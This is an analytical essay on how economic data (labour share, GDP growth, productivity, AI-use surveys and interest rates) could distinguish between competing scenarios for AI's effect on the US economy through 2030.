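US employees received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is all the income that people and companies earn from producing GDP, and in theory it equals GDP. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half.

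The 49.6 percent labour share is measured differently from the 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues use, so the gap between them doesn't show that labour's share has fallen by ten points. The 49.6 percent leaves out what self-employed people earn by working, and it is a share of a total that includes sales taxes and similar payments, which go to neither workers nor owners. Models usually divide all income between labour and capital, so the figure has to be adjusted for both before it is used in one. Suppose that out of every $100 of income, $7 is such taxes and $7 goes to the self-employed, two thirds of it for their work. Adding that two thirds to the $49.60 that employees receive gives labour about $54.30 of the $93 left after those taxes, or 58 percent.

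The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a third measure, which covers only nonfarm business and includes an estimate for the self-employed. It was 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The levels of the three measures are not comparable, so only changes within a single series can be checked against the scenarios.

*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the bureau's measure as 53.7 percent in the first quarter, and six months later it was a full point lower. That is a faster fall than in the substantial scenario, where the labour share drops by about 1.1 points a year, but the share has mostly moved between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, and changes of a point are common. The longer decline also began before generative AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates it from 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US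 labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

Profits don't follow the spread of AI closely either. EPI finds that profits' share of income at companies outside finance rose by about 5 points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, mostly before businesses used much generative AI. Workers regained 2 of those points in 2024 and 2025, while AI use was growing. Profits rose again in 2026, and in the third quarter these companies' profit per unit of output was 18.7 percent higher than a year earlier. Some of that increase could come from AI doing work that people used to do, but it could also come from high prices for scarce chips and data centres, which would lower labour's share even if AI hadn't replaced anyone.

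Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. The bureau's measure of hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose 0.7 percent more than prices over the year. Output per hour rose 2.4 percent, so workers gained a little, but most of the extra income went elsewhere.

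## Measurements that would tell the scenarios apart

A measurement can tell two scenarios apart if they imply different values for it early on and the difference is larger than the usual noise. Most of the forecasts are about GDP growth, which is noisy and reacts late. Surveys of AI use show changes early, but they often measure the wrong thing.

### How much one good year shows

Suppose you think two scenarios are equally likely, one with US growth of 2.3 percent a year and the other with 4 percent. Growth also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, and suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so about two thirds of years fall within 1.5 points of the average. The economy then grows by 4 percent. If the noise follows a bell curve, that result is more likely in the faster scenario by a factor of:

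exp((4 − 2.3)² / (2 × 1.5²)) ≈ 1.9

A year like this raises the probability of the faster scenario from 50 percent to about 66 percent. It would take five such years to reach 96 percent.

The figure of 1.5 points is about right for periods that include a downturn. From 2012 to 2025 the standard deviation of annual growth was about 1.7 points, based on the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* and closely related series for the years since 2020. The pandemic accounts for nearly all of that, because output fell by about 2 percent in 2020 and rose by about 6 percent in 2021. Without those two years, the standard deviation was only 0.4 points. An ordinary recession raises the standard deviation almost as much as the pandemic did, since it was 1.6 points from 1990 to 1994.

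A noise estimate of 0.4 points is too low, because calm periods make growth look more predictable than it is. With that estimate, a single year of 4 percent growth would multiply the odds on the faster scenario by more than eight thousand, yet the Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that the economy also grew by 4.0 percent in 1994, long before generative AI.

### What 2027 should look like

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, but some differences should appear by the end of that year. These are rough figures from extending the model's curves, not results from the paper:

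| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth during 2027 | 2.2% | 3.2% | 6% |
| Share of all work done with AI, January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| That share as a multiple of its mid-2026 level | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Productivity gain on each task done with AI | 35% | 48% | 82% |

With noise of 1.5 percentage points, growth of 3.2 percent in 2027 would raise the odds on the substantial scenario over the modest one by only a quarter. Growth of 6 percent would favour the extreme scenario over the modest one by about 25 to 1. GDP growth can therefore test the extreme scenario fairly soon, but not the other two. In June 2026, no member of the FOMC, the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates, forecast growth above 2.9 percent for 2027.

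AI use distinguishes all three scenarios better. Nobody knows the level of use very accurately, but an error that stays the same from one survey to the next largely cancels out of the change between them. The share of working hours spent using AI rose about 1.5-fold in the eighteen months to mid-2026, close to the modest pace. However, this measure leaves out much of the work that agents do on their own.

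### Indicators for 2030

The next table adds the diffusion-limited scenario. Its column is a rough estimate that assumes AI is as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people use it for only 10 to 20 percent of the work it could do. Most of the other figures come from Korinek and colleagues.

| Indicator in 2030 | Modest | Diffusion-limited | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 5 to 10% | 12% | 30% |
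| AI in health care | Helps with notes and paperwork | Helps with decisions, but a person checks each one | Handles some routine cases alone | Does most of the desk work alone |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | More than 100% | 57% | More than 100% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 50 to 90% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP growth per year (1.0% without AI) | 1.2% | 1.5 to 2.3% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
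| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56 to 59% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −1 to −4% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | About the same | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Return to capital after depreciation (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 6.6 to 7.0% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Long-term real interest rate, if investors were sure the growth would last | 3.4% | 4 to 5% | 6.4% | 16.4% |
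| Research output per researcher, compared with no AI | +1% | +1 to 5% | +5% | +21% |

The health care row is a judgement, because the model doesn't treat industries separately. The interest rates come from the textbook formula that adds 1 percentage point to expected growth. The research row compares how fast the stock of ideas grows with and without AI, for the same number of researchers.

The diffusion-limited scenario looks much like the modest or substantial one in most rows. Only the combination of very large gains on each task in trials and low use of AI distinguishes it. That combination would show that the obstacle is something other than AI itself.

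Most of these measurements already exist, but each can mislead:

| Indicator | Leading or lagging | Source | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | Leading | Census Bureau survey of firms, household surveys of hours | New wording; agents that work while nobody is using them |
| AI in health care | Leading | Census figures by industry, surveys of doctors | Transcribing notes counts the same as making a diagnosis |
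| Gain per task | Leading | Randomised trials | Old models; people who won't do their best tasks without AI |
| Share done alone | Leading | Anthropic Economic Index, worker surveys | One company's users; drafts that a person later rewrites |
| Productivity growth | Lagging | Bureau of Labor Statistics, San Francisco Fed | Investment booms, layoffs, revisions, hidden investment |
| Labour share | Lagging | Bureau of Labor Statistics | High profits from scarce chips |
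| Cognitive employment and wages | Lagging, except for new graduates | Current Population Survey, payroll records | Recessions; firms that stop hiring because they expect better AI |
| Return to capital | Lagging | National accounts | Market power; short-lived shortages |
| Real interest rates | Leading | Inflation-protected government bonds | Government borrowing; uncertain investors |
| Research per researcher | Lagging | Patent records, drug trials | More patents without better ideas |

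The return to capital is probably the least useful measurement. It differs by less than 2 percentage points between the modest and extreme scenarios, and a chip shortage could raise it by that much without any lasting change.

### Why productivity figures arrive late

Productivity growth is the most direct test of whether AI makes the economy more efficient, but it takes years to give a clear result. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that he estimated US productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average annual growth of the past decade. He thought the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm this.

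Output per hour can also rise without any new technology. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that firms often keep more staff than they need during a downturn and cut their hours afterwards. Revisions to the data can also change estimates of productivity growth. Capital Economics reported in March 2026 that productivity grew faster in 2025 than first estimated, because the government had found that employers had fewer people on their payrolls than it previously thought.

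An investment boom raises labour productivity before it raises total factor productivity (TFP). The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of high rather than low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, that probability is 57 percent based on labour productivity but only 21 percent based on TFP. The gap suggests that workers had more equipment and software but firms weren't yet using labour and capital more efficiently. The two measures also diverged in 1996, shortly before the computer boom became clear, so the low TFP figure doesn't rule out a boom now.

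The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) uses a similar model, in which productivity grows at either 1.3 or 3.0 percent a year. The gap is 1.7 points, the same as in the example with 2.3 and 4 percent growth. The model would have detected the shifts of 1997 and 2005 within about two years, much sooner than the GDP example suggests, partly because it uses quarterly data and also includes wages and consumption. If productivity growth shifted upwards at the start of 2026, we might therefore know by early 2028.

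But the model has given false alarms, mostly around recessions. In August 2024 it still pointed to low growth. Three months later it gave a 41 percent chance of high growth, largely because statisticians had revised the data. They raised their estimates of productivity growth since 2019 by 0.2 percentage points a year, and their estimates of growth in wages and consumption, which the model also uses, by more.

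Professional forecasters are even slower to notice a change. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) finds that their forecasts mostly follow recent growth. By 2004 they had raised their ten-year productivity forecast to 2.5 percent a year, just as the computer boom was ending, and growth then averaged 1.3 percent. The CBO more than doubled its projection between 1997 and 2001, but only after revised data became available. If official forecasts jump in 2028, the increase will mostly reflect productivity growth in 2026 and 2027.

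Estimates based on the time AI saves are available sooner. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, uses this method to estimate that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth in the year to early 2026, but says this is almost certainly too high.

### Nordhaus's tests for explosive growth

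The Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus wanted to know whether computers were about to cause an "economic singularity", in which growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, set out six tests and applied them to US data:

| Sign of a coming singularity | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above one) | Unclear |
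| Productivity growth is speeding up | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly |
| Productivity is rising quickly outside the technology industries, where unmeasured gains would show up | No |

The outcome in his theory depends on the elasticity. If it is above one, firms spend a larger share of their budgets on computers as computers get cheaper, and the economy increasingly resembles the computer industry. If it is below one, the weak-links argument applies.

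Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. In his simulation, this happened once capital's share of income passed 80 percent. The actual share was rising by about 0.47 points a year, so he estimated that it would reach 80 percent in about 2100 and concluded that the singularity was not near.

His conclusion was right for 2017, but the 80 percent threshold would give no warning of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which growth reaches 15.4 percent when capital's share is only 55 percent. The scenario is unusual because the share rises by 15 points in about four years. The speed of the change would therefore be a better test than the level, and much better than extrapolating a straight line from the old data.

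The elasticity test is also hard to apply to AI now, because spending on almost any new product rises while it is spreading. Spending on AI computing more than doubled in 2025 while the price of AI fell sharply, but this could reflect the spread of AI rather than easy substitution. Firms that already use AI for everything it can do would provide better evidence. If AI's share of their budgets kept rising as it got cheaper, weak links would look less important.

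The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, updates the tests every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*. It kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital, and dropped the others. The lab left out the ratio of capital to output because it may rise as chips pile up before AI is useful, then fall once the chips become productive enough.

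On 1 July 2026 the tracker rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of explosive growth, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is higher than in 80 percent of simulations based on its history before 2020, and as strong evidence if it is higher than in 95 percent. Even if nothing had changed, you would expect two or three of the 12 to reach at least the mild level by chance. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of capital made up of software and research, and both were already rising before generative AI. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

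Its most useful addition is the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of capital, counting every supplier. When you buy a computer, some of the money also pays the people who assembled it, made its chips and mined the metals. If these workers' share fell to zero, machines would be making machines without human help, as the case for explosive growth requires. An ordinary boom in AI investment couldn't easily produce the same change. In electronics, capital's share was flat or slightly falling.

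Interest rates are hard to interpret because economists disagree about whether explosive growth would raise or lower them. The Stanford lab expects it to raise real rates, and in July rated them as mild evidence. Nordhaus expected real rates to fall to zero as machines became superintelligent.

### Wage gaps, hospitals and laboratories

AI Frontiers' May 2026 commentary divides the disagreement into three questions: which jobs AI can automate, whether institutions will let it do so, and whether AI can do research. It proposes data for each question.

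One proposed test of whether AI can do only easy tasks or hard ones too is to compare wages across occupations. By this test, if copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep theirs, Acemoglu is right that AI can do only easy tasks. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain, AI is learning the hard tasks too. But tradespeople such as electricians would also do well in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI does very demanding desk work but can't do physical work. Comparing easy and hard desk jobs would be a better test. If AI lowered pay for copywriters but not for lawyers or engineers, that would support Acemoglu.

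The second question is whether AI use in health care and other regulated work rises or plateaus, which would show whether institutions can adapt. According to the commentary in May, AI use was below 10 percent in most sectors and the sceptics were ahead. By November, about a quarter of health care businesses used AI, which weakens the sceptics' case somewhat. But a clinic counts as a user even if its AI only writes up notes. A better measure would be how often AI makes decisions that nobody checks, and what share of those decisions insurers will cover.

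The commentary's suggested measures for research are patents per dollar of research spending, the time from starting a project to filing a patent, and success rates in drug trials. The clearest sign of rapid automation would be research output that grows with computing power instead of the number of researchers. None of these had clearly changed by May. They also change slowly, since a drug that AI designs in 2026 may not finish trials until the 2030s. Fields where AI can check its own results, such as mathematics and software, should change first, but success there wouldn't show that AI can speed up drug trials.

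### The Carnegie indicators

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) recommends tracking how capable and reliable AI is on real work, whether it replaces workers or helps them, and how much the earliest adopters use it, since they show what other firms may do later. Tawil suggests following company spending on AI, junior hiring in professions exposed to AI, and what wages, job postings and time-use surveys show about the work that remains.

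Results can vary widely between capability tests. In one test that Tawil describes, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at least as good as professionals' on 83 percent of tasks that take a person about seven hours. In another, the best AI system matched human quality on only 4.17 percent of freelance projects that take several days. Both results are from March 2026, and newer models are stronger. The longer projects are closer to what an employer pays for. If AI could complete most of them and firms still hardly used it, the obstacle would clearly be slow diffusion.

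Tawil also criticises the Census survey for not showing how much firms use AI, and proposes that the Labor Department combine AI companies' usage records with data from payroll firms. This would be the most valuable new measurement for telling the scenarios apart, because it could show what happens to pay and hiring at the firms where AI does more of the work. However, AI companies may not want to share their records, and a firm's total use would be hard to calculate if it uses several AI systems.

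Tawil also wants economists and policy researchers to identify thresholds that would trigger stronger intervention. Thresholds make it harder to explain away unexpected results.

### Slow adoption or weak links

Slow adoption and weak links are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both are consistent with very capable AI and fairly ordinary growth. National figures won't distinguish them, but data from firms that already use AI for everything it can do might.

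Suppose one law firm has AI review every lease and draft every contract, and both jobs now take a tenth of the time. If the firm completes twice as many deals per lawyer while its rivals have barely changed, the rivals could probably do the same, and slow adoption is holding the industry back. If it completes only 5 percent more, because each deal still waits for the other side to agree, then weak links are the main limit. (It also has to be true that the AI's work is good. If lawyers spend all the saved time correcting it, the AI is the problem.)

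Pay is a second way to tell the scenarios apart. If weak links are limiting growth, negotiation should become scarcer and better paid as drafting becomes almost free, and drafting's share of clients' legal budgets should shrink. If firms aren't using AI, neither pay for negotiation nor drafting's share of budgets should change much.

Some early evidence favours slow adoption. Tawil cites an experiment in which researchers from INSEAD and Harvard Business School trained randomly chosen startups to use AI. Those startups later earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, so many firms may be missing large gains because they don't know how to get them. But startups have few old habits to change, and these may have taken some of their extra revenue from competitors. To rule that out, a study would have to measure output per worker across a whole industry where AI use is nearly universal. Software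 will probably be the first such industry.

### A slow start or a lasting plateau

Repeating the same trial with each new generation of models is the best way to tell whether AI's small effects so far are a slow start or a lasting plateau. The gain on each task stays at 35 percent in the modest scenario but reaches 82 percent by the start of 2028 in the extreme one, well before much of the effect appears in GDP.

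This is difficult because people may refuse to work without AI, as many programmers did in METR's second trial. Companies could avoid the problem by giving new models to some teams a few months before others, as the software firm did with its customer support agents. They would then be comparing a new model with an old one, and nobody would have to work without AI.

The other measurement to watch is the share of work done with AI. If it stays flat while each new model does clearly better in trials, the plateau comes from institutions and could end once they change. If trial results also stop improving, the plateau comes from AI itself. Two flat years would be fairly strong evidence of a plateau, but one could be noise or a change in the survey.

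### What would count against each view

Acemoglu's view is the easiest to test soon. He expects AI to affect about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. If people were using AI for 5 percent of all work by the end of 2027, with today's gains of 35 percent or more on each task, TFP would already be about 0.9 percent higher, more than he predicted for the whole decade. His estimate would be clearly refuted if the share of work done with AI reached the substantial scenario's 12 percent by 2030. If it stayed below 3 percent, that would support him, provided that the reason was AI's limited abilities and not slow adoption by firms.

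Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, so low use in 2027 would be only weak evidence for their view. Their forecast would be hard to defend if hospitals, insurers and government agencies were already letting AI make important decisions without a person checking each one. By 2030, a diffusion share of 40 percent or more, including in regulated industries, would be strong evidence against it. Cowen's estimate of an extra half a percentage point of growth is too small to test with GDP data by 2030, but three years of growth above 4 percent without another obvious cause would suggest it is far too low.

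Fast growth alone wouldn't refute the weak-links view, since growth passes 6 percent by 2030 in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. By the end of 2027, the best evidence against the view would be a doubling or tripling of early adopters' total output, not just their speed at single tasks. By 2030, the best evidence would be robots doing care work and skilled trades cheaply, or growth of 10 percent or more without a rise in the relative pay of people doing the remaining human tasks. If AI took over most desk work and growth still stayed near 3 percent, Jones would look right.

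The first real test of the extreme scenario comes in 2027. Growth of 3 percent that year would shift the odds in favor of the modest scenario over the extreme one by a factor of about 6, unless a recession or some other shock explained the result. The AI Futures Project's contributors would be wrong if, without a deliberate slowdown, no AI could replace the best human AI researchers by the end of that year. If by 2030 AI and robots could do nearly every job and growth had been below 5 percent for two or three years, that would be strong evidence against explosive growth. If AI still couldn't do those jobs, the forecasts of rapid progress would have failed, but Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about what happens once AI can do nearly all human work would remain untested.
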